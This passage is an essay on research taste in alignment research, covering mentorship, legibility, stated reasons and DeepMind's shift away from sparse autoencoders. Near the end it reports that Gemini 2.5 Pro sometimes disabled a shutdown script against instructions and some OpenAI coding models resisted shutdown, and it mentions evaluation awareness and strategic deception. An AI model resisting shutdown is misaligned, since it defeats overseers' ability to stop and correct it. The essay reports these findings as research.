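- reading the history of science, to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored
- asking where the researcher's own community has been wrong, and putting the best case for a rival school

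He also describes ways taste goes wrong. Some researchers become attached to a direction they fell into by accident, and he advises them to spend a week or two every year or two asking what they would choose if starting from scratch. Others try to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work in the area.

Nearly all of this involves putting judgments into words, but Olah doesn't want researchers to choose by argument alone. He advises against working on something unexciting even if it seems more important, because people are much less effective when they are bored. Ideally, he writes, researchers should become most excited about the problems they think are most important.

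In the mentor exercise, random errors in the mentor's scores tend to cancel out over many ideas, but the student learns any consistent blind spot the mentor has, however many ideas the mentor rates. The experienced researchers whom Baig, Joren and Benton tested barely agreed with each other, so two students who practised faithfully with different mentors might end up with quite different taste. Comparing one's expectations with other people's results is safer, because the feedback comes from an experiment.

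Christian Szegedy, replying to Olah, said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that people had at first dismissed most of his best work. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias.

### Whether taste can be taught

Hamming and Polanyi believed taste was unteachable only in the sense that nobody can teach it by explanation. They thought one person could still help another acquire it. In Polanyi's example, a medical student learns to read X-rays by sitting beside a radiologist, and Hamming offered himself as a coach. Neither Nanda nor Olah regards taste as a gift that people either have or lack.

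Teachers can pass on the part of taste that people can put into words. Sherburn's heuristics, which Orpheus16 and danesherbs wrote up, were among the most valuable things he learned as a trainee in MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. One is to check whether he can explain the research question in a few sentences, and another is to check whether any possible result would change his mind. MAIA, a student group at MIT, assigns the accounts by Christiano and Perez in an eight-week course, and expects students to be able to apply practical heuristics and evaluate research agendas by the end.

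It is harder to show that mentors pass on the rest. MATS now places around 120 fellows with around 100 mentors in each round, and taste is one of the three qualities it aims to develop. MATS defines taste as good judgment about research direction, including when to give up on one. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. They reported average improvements of 1.35 points in research taste, 1.53 in depth of technical skill, 1.93 in breadth of knowledge and 1.25 in constructing a theory of change. Mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme for 38% of them.

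These averages are weak evidence that the programme improved anyone's taste. People who have worked hard at something they enjoyed tend to feel they got better at it, and Nanda's warning about early conviction applies especially to them. The averages also don't show how much similar people outside the programme improved over the same months. But they don't suggest that taste is unusually hard to teach, since scholars thought they had gained about as much in taste as in constructing a theory of change, the explicit skill closest to it.

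Perez is optimistic too. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), he lists the skills he looks for in collaborators and estimates that most people can become good or better at them with 6 to 18 months of practice. But he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and only 10% to high-level direction, which includes working out which problems are important. He often sets the direction himself for junior collaborators, so someone could spend a successful year with him and get little practice at choosing problems.

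In *How (not) to choose a research project*, three MATS trainees who worked under the alignment researcher John Wentworth describe practising how to choose projects. They spent the first day on strategies for finding good ones. The project they chose was a general method for turning intuitive ideas, such as roundness or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, into exact mathematical concepts. Then they did some reading, talked to another researcher, decided that the project "sucked" and started again. They had learned to drop an idea quickly, which is useful if the idea is bad, but they couldn't find out whether this one was because they never ran the project.

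MATS has since started to test applicants' taste directly. In its summer 2026 round, about 394 of some 600 applicants at one stage took a scored exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examines whether the scores predict which applicants get ranked. Even a strong link would show only that the selectors favour the same people who score well on the test. But MATS could give such a test to fellows before and after the programme, and at the same times to applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the fellows improved more, that would be much better evidence that the programme improves taste than the fellows' own ratings are, provided that whoever marked the test knew which research directions were good.

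## What is lost when research must be explained to managers and funders

Mentors may be able to pass on taste, but most people who control budgets never trained under one, so they have to rely on what researchers tell them. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that administrators in this position simplify what they govern so that they can understand it, and in doing so often destroy practical knowledge they did not know they needed. Scott wrote about forests, farms and cities, but defenders of taste can use his argument to explain how an organisation full of good researchers might end up doing timid research.

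### Scott's forest

Scott calls what administrators want "legibility". His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), published in the online magazine Cato Unbound, summarises the idea with the example of a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name tells the locals where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher can't use the name, and on state maps the road is Route 77.

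Route 77 does no harm, but officials do when they reshape the world to match their simplified description of it. In the eighteenth century, Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from their forests. Foresters sorted the trees in sample plots into five sizes, estimated the timber in each, and worked out how much they could cut every year. Their figures left out the leaves that villagers fed to animals, the bark they used for medicine, and nearly all the other plants and wildlife. The foresters then planted forests that were easier to count, with Norway spruce or Scotch pine of the same age in straight rows. Crews could manage them by following a few simple rules.

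For nearly a century this gave steady yields at low cost and became the world standard. But the undergrowth, dead wood and animals of the old forest had been building up the soil. Once the new trees had used up that soil, growth fell steeply, and foresters had to buy fertiliser and try to bring back the birds and insects.

People sometimes respond to inspection by changing the thing being inspected. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants then built houses with as few openings as possible, and Scott says this harmed their health for more than a century.

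Scott also gives reasons to want legibility. An outsider who doesn't understand a place depends on a local guide, who can mislead them, and local elites kept their affairs obscure to resist the state. A funder who accepts "trust my taste" depends on the researcher in the same way. In a reply to Scott, the economist Brad DeLong argued that a state can't protect people it can't see.

### How the same thing could happen to research

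The head of a laboratory with thirty projects might ask each team for regular reports. The teams would report papers, milestones and scores on proxy tasks, but leave out the odd result that someone noticed last week or the feeling that a technique is close to working. At this point the head would have lost only some detail.

The head then uses the reports to decide which projects to continue. A project with clear milestones, like the search for a planted goal, looks better than an open-ended one like the Assistant project. Researchers notice which projects continue. Some propose similar projects, some keep their stranger ideas to themselves, and some leave. After a few years the head may see nothing wrong, because every project in the reports is producing the promised results and the reports don't include ideas that nobody proposed.

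*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarises several studies of grants that support parts of this account. Novel proposals tend to get lower ratings, and in a Swiss funding programme, scientists whose work was more novel got lower ratings and were less likely to win money. Another study found that competitively funded projects were more novel on average, but only among high-status scientists; among low-status scientists, they were less novel. Researchers with strong reputations may be freer to propose unusual work.

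These results don't isolate the effect of asking for reasons. Competitive grants differ from other funding in many ways, and some novel proposals may deserve their low ratings.

### Written procedures and new inventions

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman looked for a similar effect inside companies. In *Process management and technological innovation* (2002), they followed photography and paint firms from 1980 to 1999 and counted each firm's certifications under ISO 9000, a quality standard introduced in 1987. To be certified, a firm must satisfy an outside inspector that it follows its own written procedures.

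Benner and Tushman then measured how much each firm's patents built on knowledge used in its earlier patents. They called this exploitation, and moving into areas new to the firm exploration. As photography firms gained certifications, they produced significantly fewer patents based entirely on knowledge new to them. Patents that drew on existing knowledge for up to nearly 40% of their content also became less common relative to those that drew on it for 80% or more. Certification was therefore associated with less moderate and less radical exploration. Paint firms showed a similar but weaker pattern.

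They think this happens because process management makes a firm's routines more uniform and also affects which innovations the firm selects. Managers can measure a small improvement to an existing product much more easily than the promise of a product that does not exist yet. Benner gave the example of a company that tries to improve its patenting by counting patents. The company may well get more patents, but each will be less inventive than before.

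The loss of exploration mattered more in photography than in paint, because digital cameras were replacing film, while paint makers were mostly cutting costs and reducing solvents. Benner and Tushman (2015) argued in *Reflections on the 2013 Decade Award* that process management can improve performance in a stable business but makes it harder for a firm to adapt when the business changes. Alignment is closer to photography in this respect, because methods that work on current models may fail on later ones.

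The study was observational, and firms chose when to seek certification. A firm that had decided to get more out of its existing products might have applied for certificates and also patented inventions closer to its earlier work, without one causing the other. Yiu, Lam and Yeung (2021), in *Process Institutionalization Crowds Out Innovativeness?*, describe an opposing view in operations management, that a well-established system should make firms better at exploration too. A chief executive of 3M blamed Six Sigma, a related programme for reducing defects, for putting sameness ahead of creativity, but Benner and Tushman accept that such anecdotes can't show cause.

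ISO 9000 also requires certified firms to keep following the procedures they wrote down, whereas a researcher who explains why they started a project can still change direction the next week. The study is therefore much better evidence against holding exploratory researchers to a fixed procedure than against asking them why they chose a problem.

Benner and Tushman proposed putting exploratory work in separate units, free of the process rules, with senior managers connecting them to the rest of the firm. An AI company could do the same by holding most of its alignment teams to milestones and exempting a few, though it would still have to decide which researchers deserved the exemption.

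### What bomb designers could not write down

Scott's argument also assumes that researchers have valuable knowledge that reports leave out. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two social scientists at Edinburgh, found a good deal of such knowledge at American nuclear weapons laboratories, which had strong reasons to keep careful records. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff for a 1995 study that also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

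The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs up to a million lines long. They still said the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only 50%. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust and whether a small change to a weapon mattered. A newcomer needed about five years of working with senior designers to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to write a secret textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

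The Soviet bomb suggests how much a written description can leave out. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed account of the American design. As MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, an article for The Independent, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. They spent much of that time producing plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked. But Britain also took longer than the Americans to build a bomb, even though several British scientists had worked on the American one.

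MacKenzie and Spinardi give reasons to doubt that bomb design always depends heavily on unstated judgment. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and saying that they couldn't work from theory alone helped their case. Researchers who would rather not justify their choices have a similar interest in saying that taste can't be explained. Other countries also seem to have built first bombs that worked, mostly without much personal contact with earlier programmes. Basic designs tolerate errors, so unstated judgment probably matters most for advanced ones.

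The designers had to defend their judgment to one another. Senior colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, and one designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test. He had seen men in tears over the reaction to their ideas. The designers' tacit skill survived this questioning, perhaps because the reviewers had the same skill. A designer could rely on them to understand a half-finished explanation.

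An alignment researcher may lose little of a hunch when explaining it to a close colleague, but the same hunch may look empty to an official who has never trained a model. A funder could reduce this loss by having working researchers read the proposals, though those researchers may disagree about which are good.

### What leaves with the people who know it

Organisations that rely on unwritten knowledge can lose it when people retire. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, then closed the plant. It decided in 2000 to make Fogbank again, but the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the process and almost all the expert staff had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The nuclear agency denied that it had lost the knowledge, as the Center for Arms Control and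 Non-Proliferation reports, but it had trouble making the material, and the warhead programme had delays and extra costs.

The agency's staff eventually succeeded by reconstructing the process from historical records, according to a Los Alamos article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The agency says the new material is at least as good as the old. The original workers may have had skills they never wrote down, but their successors managed without those skills, with some difficulty.

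Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made the plutonium cores of most American warheads, left behind many more records. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings, stored in a vault in Denver.

Some knowledge, like the length of the leads in the lasers Collins studied, stays unwritten only because nobody has tried to record it. The weapons programs calculate many quantities that designers would otherwise have had to estimate. The failed textbook shows that efforts to write knowledge down have limits, but a laboratory can't know where those limits are until someone tries.

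### One page or twenty

Reporting can take up a lot of researchers' time. *Reforming research funding* (2025) cites an estimate that applicants bear about 85% of the total cost of competing for grants. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) describes how academics without enough administrative support must also become budget planners, project managers and compliance experts.

These demands can grow even when a funder tries to limit them. The US Department of Energy set up a fusion programme to pay companies for reaching milestones, and its managers wanted to ask only for the information needed to check each one. *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) describes how they ended up with a reporting checklist based on a standard form of nearly 20 pages. The parts that caused the most difficulty concerned patents, collaborating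 organisations, foreign connections and other funding, none of which would have shown whether a company had chosen a good problem.

No study seems to have measured how reporting affects alignment teams. Writing a one-page rationale would take a team perhaps only an afternoon. It would cause the harm that Benner and Tushman describe only if the team had to keep reporting and was penalized for departing from what it first wrote.

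Even a one-page explanation could affect which projects get funded, as the short form probably did in the Alignment Project's first round. If every funder judged these pages the same way, researchers would soon learn which ideas to leave out, and the field could become more uniform.

How much is lost depends largely on what a funder will accept as a reason. The Assistant team could have written honestly that they wanted to spend two months looking around inside a model, didn't know what they would find, and would stop if nothing turned up. If a funder sometimes approves a proposal like that, researchers have little reason to hide their hunches or invent a theory of impact. If the team's leader left after six weeks, a successor could also learn from the proposal why the project had started, though not how to run the experiments.

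Defenders of research taste still have reason to be wary of even a short form, given what happened to the fusion programme. Before agreeing to write one, a team could ask who will read it and whether anyone will grade the next six months of work against it.

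## The case for requiring stated reasons

Many people in and around alignment research think researchers should write a one-page rationale for the problems they choose, even though writing it takes a team an afternoon and may lead it to drop some of its stranger ideas. They argue that if a researcher never states a judgment, nobody can find mistakes in it, add to it or learn from it.

### Being easy to argue with

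The blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand checks the claims in nonfiction books to decide how far to trust them. In *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), she argues that being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct. Writing has this virtue if readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and how to check them. She calls it epistemic legibility, taking the word "legible" from James C. Scott, and accepts that demanding too much of it does harm.

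Van Nostrand's example of a legible mistake is *Mindset*, by the psychologist Carol Dweck. In one of Dweck's experiments, adults praised some children for being smart and others for working hard. Afterwards, 67% of the children praised for effort chose challenging goals, compared with 8% of those praised for intelligence. Van Nostrand thinks Dweck is very wrong, but Dweck described the experiment in enough detail for critics to say exactly what they doubt. One critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, objected that the two kinds of praise differed by only three short words in the middle of a sentence.

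She contrasts this with the early Covid pandemic, when the American CDC and the World Health Organization said the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns. She could not find out where they got this idea. Someone eventually spent dozens or even hundreds of hours tracing the number and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most infections. Van Nostrand argues that people could have found the mistake much more easily if the agencies had named their source.

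Stated reasons also let people combine what they know. A colleague with data on how easily researchers find planted goals could correct the fourth step of the argument for the hidden-goal project and accept the rest. If the researcher had said only that the project felt promising, the colleague might never have realised that the data mattered.

Writing reasons down can also benefit the writer. In the comments on Van Nostrand's essay, one reader said that writing legibly had led them to discover weak spots in their own beliefs.

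A clear style can mislead a reader. Van Nostrand remembered Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states, as unusually easy to check. When she checked it, she found that he had not defined "state" in the first three chapters. A funder who skims a fluent proposal could easily miss a gap like that.

### What an unstated judgment can hide

A senior researcher might spend three years on a method, hire four people to work on it and make her name with it, then appeal to her taste to justify continuing. She may have noticed something that outsiders can't see. But she may also dread telling the four people that the project is over, or not want to start again as a beginner in another area. She would appeal to taste in each case, and motivated reasoning could keep her from knowing her real reason.

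Asking for reasons doesn't remove these motives, since a clever person can argue well for a project she wants to keep. But she would have to commit to a claim, perhaps that the method will work on a larger model by the summer. If it doesn't, her colleagues can ask why she is still working on it. Her junior staff probably gain the most, because it is easier to tell a famous researcher "I don't see why the third step follows" than "I don't trust your taste".

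An unstated judgment is also hard to pass on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of Michael Faraday in *2018 Update* (2018). Intuition guided Faraday to many discoveries about electricity and magnetism, but he could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed it in a few equations, and Soares thinks physicists could build on the subject quickly only after that. The example also supports relying on taste, because Faraday's intuitions were mostly right and he needed them to make his discoveries.

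### Few chances to learn from failure

In most fields, a funder can trust hunches and learn from the results. An investor who backs fifty companies on instinct will find out in a few years which ones failed and can then back different people. But if a very powerful AI system escapes its developers' control, they may not get another try.

Soares believes that people need to understand an AI system in theory before they use it on real problems, and that the more powerful it is, the more precisely they have to aim it. If this is right, critics have to find the mistakes that researchers in other fields would discover when something failed, and they can't do that unless they know the argument. If a researcher offers only a hunch, others have to wait for a test, which may come too late.

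This seems to me the best argument for stated reasons in alignment particularly, but it is not decisive. 

If developers get few attempts, they also need the best judgment available, and some of the people who have it may be unable to explain it. The number of attempts also isn't fixed. Researchers already learn from small failures in current models, although they disagree about how much they can infer from these failures about stronger models.

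### Reasoning transparency

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research now called Coefficient Giving, has guidance on how to state reasons. Muehlhauser (2017) wrote it for people producing analyses. Its goal, which he called reasoning transparency, is to let readers work out how far to change their minds. He recommends that writers open with a summary of their main conclusions, say which considerations matter most, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

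The support can be weak as long as the writer admits it. Muehlhauser accepts support such as skimming a few studies, a vague impression from talking to experts, and "a general intuition you have about how the world works". If writers cannot give much of their reasoning, he wants them to say so.

He did this himself in a report on which animals are conscious. He published a probability for each species, next to a table of factors such as how the animals' brains compare. He had used his intuition to produce the probabilities, then thought about what seemed to be influencing him, and only then filled in the table, though a reader would naturally assume that he had calculated the probabilities from it. He told readers about this process, and added that he had little reason to think his judgments on the subject were well calibrated.

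Open Philanthropy did not apply the idea to all its work. In *How we're thinking about openness and information sharing*, it rejected the goal of explaining its thinking so fully that outsiders could understand and criticise every decision. It also stopped writing in depth about most grants by default. Even an organisation that valued stated reasons found that the drawbacks of giving them could outweigh the benefits.

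### Kulveit's reply

In *Limits to Legibility* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit offered a "gentle pushback" by asking readers to imagine demanding reasons from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AlphaGo has roughly two parts. One searches through a tree of possible moves and replies, which a person can read as a series of board positions. The other is a neural network that estimates how promising a position is. Its estimate depends on a huge number of past games, and it is extremely hard to explain how particular games led to it. A programmer could print out the search, but that would leave out the neural network, which is the most important part.

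Kulveit thinks human experts are similar to AlphaGo. They can explain some of their reasoning step by step, but mastery often consists of a well-trained black box that produces a feeling. He also suggests that people reach conclusions by one mental process and justify them by another, so someone may reach a conclusion through the black box and then think of a plausible argument for it. Refuting the argument doesn't really change their mind, because it was never what convinced them. A programmer could get the same effect from AlphaGo by picking out a few lines of play that agree with the network. These might persuade a human player, who would still not know why the network rated the position highly.

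He expects that a strong norm of giving reasons would lead people to invent more of these substitute arguments and to make worse decisions, as a Go master would if he played only the moves he could best justify. It might also lead someone to abandon a good judgment because a critic had defeated the weak argument offered for it.

Kulveit illustrates this with a conversation about whether to teach someone a system for organising their tasks. One speaker feels that it won't help. When asked why, the speaker mentions some research they read about on Twitter, hears that the studies are weak, and gives in. In the version Kulveit prefers, the speaker admits they can't explain the feeling, but says that it probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

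Kulveit thinks society would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and that people who rely on judgment they can't explain should describe the experience that trained it. Muehlhauser's account of his animal probabilities comes close to doing this. The two differ mainly over how hard to press people for reasons, because Kulveit worries that most people under pressure will give a fake argument instead of admitting that they can't explain their view.

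### What counts as a won game

AlphaGo's programmers could trust a network they couldn't interpret because every game ended in a win or a loss. They didn't need to know why it rated a position highly if it kept winning. AlphaGo also played much better with search than with the network alone, so explicit checking helped even in Go.

Alignment researchers get several kinds of feedback, but none is as clear as winning a game. Predicting the results of a hundred quick experiments is useful practice, though mostly for experimental taste. Scores on proxy tasks also come quickly but can mislead, as the 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Approval from mentors and colleagues is plentiful, but a researcher who learns from it may only get better at predicting what they will approve of. Nobody has yet seen the most important result, which is whether the work helps keep a far more capable system safe.

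Kulveit recognises part of this difficulty. He thinks disagreements between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, often come down to taste. Nanda and another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, have also disagreed in public over taste, in their case about interpretability. A newcomer watching Christiano and Yudkowsky is like a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position, but the newcomer can't ask them to play each other, because in a sense they are on the same side. Go players, however, become grandmasters by winning games. Christiano and Yudkowsky have each thought about AI safety for more than a decade, which shows experience but not that their intuitions are accurate.

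The record in Kulveit's preferred conversation also needs checking, because if most people give up on such systems, someone who always predicted failure would be right more than half the time. Still, by citing a record, the speaker has given the listener something to ask about.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. AI researchers routinely post their papers online. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

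One of Soares's reasons was that insights into how to aim an AI system might also help people build more powerful ones, and he thought it very hard to predict which insights would. Researchers who worried about this were avoiding whole areas of thought, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. He also expected faster progress without "pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". He compared MIRI's ideas at the time to Faraday's notebooks, and thought most scientists could wait for a mathematical theory like Maxwell's equations.

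Fear of helping others build dangerous AI is a reason for secrecy even when researchers can explain their work, so only the wish to avoid justifying intuitions is relevant to research taste. Soares also acknowledged that he expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism, and raise money from donors who could not see the work.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than current machine learning. He did not know whether the team had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

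Ambitious research often fails even when it is done openly, so the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But without the details, outsiders can't judge which of Soares's explanations is right, and another group could spend years repeating the attempt. Open Philanthropy, which valued transparent reasoning, gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020 even though the public couldn't inspect the research.

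During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked for a list of its outputs and budgets. Duncan Sabien, who works there, replied that secrecy was not why MIRI published no full list. MIRI wanted to try many unusual things "without exhaustive justification of each one", and Sabien added that donors who wanted a specific product should give it less money. Asked which projects had succeeded, Sabien named MIRI's early theoretical work and a recent book, and described a later research push as the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. Sabien also said that MIRI's own estimates of a project's chances seemed "pretty calibrated". MIRI could let outsiders check this by publishing old estimates beside the results, without describing any dangerous ideas.

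### Problems that leaders cannot easily understand

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai defends work on problems that are hard to explain. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if they find it obscure or tend to overlook it. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see an unsolved problem, but once researchers have solved the legible problems, leaders may go ahead even though illegible ones remain. Solving a legible problem could therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that solving legible problems may have little value or even do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

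Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems despite problems everyone can see, solving those problems makes the systems safer without speeding up their release. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release.

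Others thought legible problems were better to work on because researchers can often demonstrate them in current models and test solutions. According to Dai, Christiano's view implies that researchers have to work on some legible problems first to gain the knowledge and skills they need to solve harder ones. Wentworth was more sympathetic to Dai but had a different worry, that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was training models on human feedback.

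Readers also complained that Dai gave no examples. Dai had left them out because he expected most people to dismiss any problem that was truly illegible to them. He later published a list in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), which includes whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to avoid disastrous mistakes. A commenter answered that if people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can describe how it would lead to catastrophe, it probably won't. That rule is reasonable if people have really tried to describe how, but a neglected problem may lack a clear description because hardly anyone has tried.

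Dai's argument began with feeling "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai woke up one day with an explanation, which may not have been the true cause of the feeling. But writing it down let other people dispute the assumption about leaders. In the discussion that followed, Dai said that understanding the point intuitively without writing it down was "almost as bad as completely missing it".

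### Hard problems and missing reasons

A problem can be hard to explain even when the researcher has good reasons for choosing it. A minister might not understand why an AI system's philosophical ability matters, but Dai can set out the argument for another researcher to criticise. A researcher can also choose an easily understood problem, such as stopping chatbots from helping terrorists, without giving a reason for preferring it to ten others. Dai's essay supports funding problems that most leaders don't understand, but it doesn't support researchers who won't say why they chose them.

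Dai makes a similar distinction in the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. When a commenter suggested frowning on people who do alignment work at AI companies, Dai partly agreed but wanted to exempt those "who can give reasons" why their work was not legible or was still worth doing.

Van Nostrand calls fragile early ideas "butterfly ideas". She thinks people may ask others not to criticise these ideas sharply, but in return should not ask anyone to do much because of them. By this rule, a hunch could justify a small request, like two months for the Assistant project. MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in 2020, so by the same rule it owed its donors a much fuller account of its reasons, which it could have given privately to a few people able to judge the work.

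## A dispute over taste in interpretability research

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, published a long explanation of why it had changed its research programme. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now wanted to work on narrower safety problems and check its progress with experiments. Several well-known alignment researchers replied, and they disagreed about how far researchers should follow their curiosity when choosing what to work on. Less than a year later, a researcher elsewhere argued that much of the field had started from a mistake about how networks work.

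### Splitting a network's activity into features

When a language model reads a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number belongs to a neuron, a small unit that responds more strongly to some inputs than to others. If every neuron responded to one recognisable thing, researchers could begin to understand a model by listing what its neurons detect. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding.

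The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons as long as the concepts don't interfere with each other. Researchers then have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for unpacking them. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations, x, into a much longer list of features, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then uses f to rebuild an approximation of the original list, x̂. In a simple version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

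‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Anthropic's researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

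### A year of reconstruction scores

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would give a readable version of any activation. The team compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of features. A common test puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next word.

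The scores improved, and the method kept working when researchers applied it to much larger models. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned little in the first six months about whether it was getting what it had hoped for. A perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but seemed highly unrealistic, and nobody knew how useful a smaller reconstruction error would be. The team now thinks it made significant tactical mistakes.

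Other researchers had doubts at the time. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into a model usually made it predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage in a way that made it look small. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though he thought converting the damage to computing power was difficult. "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality," he wrote, but he guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

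The team learned much more when it tested autoencoders on specific tasks. One of its proxy tasks involved probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. The team predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. They did no better than a simpler method at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and the team admits that a year earlier it would have predicted the opposite.

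Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers uncover a planted goal. The team still regards them as a powerful tool for discovery, but it cut back its work on them because it thought they didn't justify the effort the field was spending on them. It doubts it could have confidently reached that conclusion from reconstruction scores.

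This is good evidence against using reconstruction error to guide a research programme. It is weaker evidence against autoencoders, because the team tried them on a limited set of tasks and other people might find tasks that suit autoencoders better.

### Curiosity with a time limit

The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity, but only for a period they fix in advance, and it aims for a good sign within two weeks. Every few days, the researchers ask whether they have found anything interesting or are pursuing something unproductive. When the time is up, they try to show that what they learned makes a difference on some proxy task. They may choose the task afterwards, and it can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. If they can't find such a task, they may extend the project once for another fixed period.

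The post says that exploratory work needs more "research taste" than focused work. It advises people who have explored several times without validating anything to switch to focused projects for a while. But it accepts looser limits for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which it describes as unusually successful at exploration. The Assistant project, which Lindsey mentored, ran well past DeepMind's two-week target before it had a clear question.

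DeepMind's rule is therefore a compromise between trusting taste and asking for reasons. Researchers may start with a hunch they can't defend, but they need evidence to keep going, and people with a good record get more time. A funder could use the same rule for small grants.

The team had a particular reason to distrust its own taste, which was that interpretability researchers, itself included, tend to prefer fancy techniques. It gives an example in which a simple one was enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test where it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the script that would do this, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they told it that shutting down took priority, it always complied.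 (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resisted.)

Proxy tasks also carry risks, as the team acknowledges. A lie detector that only flags a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a tool may be useful without giving a true explanation of the model. It asks pragmatic researchers to be honest about whether they are measuring a tool's usefulness or the truth of its explanation.

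The team also considers the objection that the most important insights come from exploration nobody could have planned, and that researchers who set short time limits miss them. "We think this might be true!" it writes. Members disagree about how much weight to give the point. They agree that some researchers should do undirected work, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. The team doesn't estimate how many do, and concedes that it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

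### Ngo, Shah, Dai and Hendrycks reply

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the post's way of reasoning might steer people away from important science. He disliked its emphasis on theories of change, comparative advantage and work that would prove useful within ten years. In what he called a provocative version of his claim, he said that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for them in advance". He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then trying to do so before they had invented the theory.

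Newton and Darwin made breakthroughs that no funding form could have anticipated. But choosing successful scientists as examples invites survivorship bias, so they can't show how often curiosity leads to a breakthrough. The objection also applies better to DeepMind's focused projects, which start from a theory of change, than to its exploratory ones, which don't need one.

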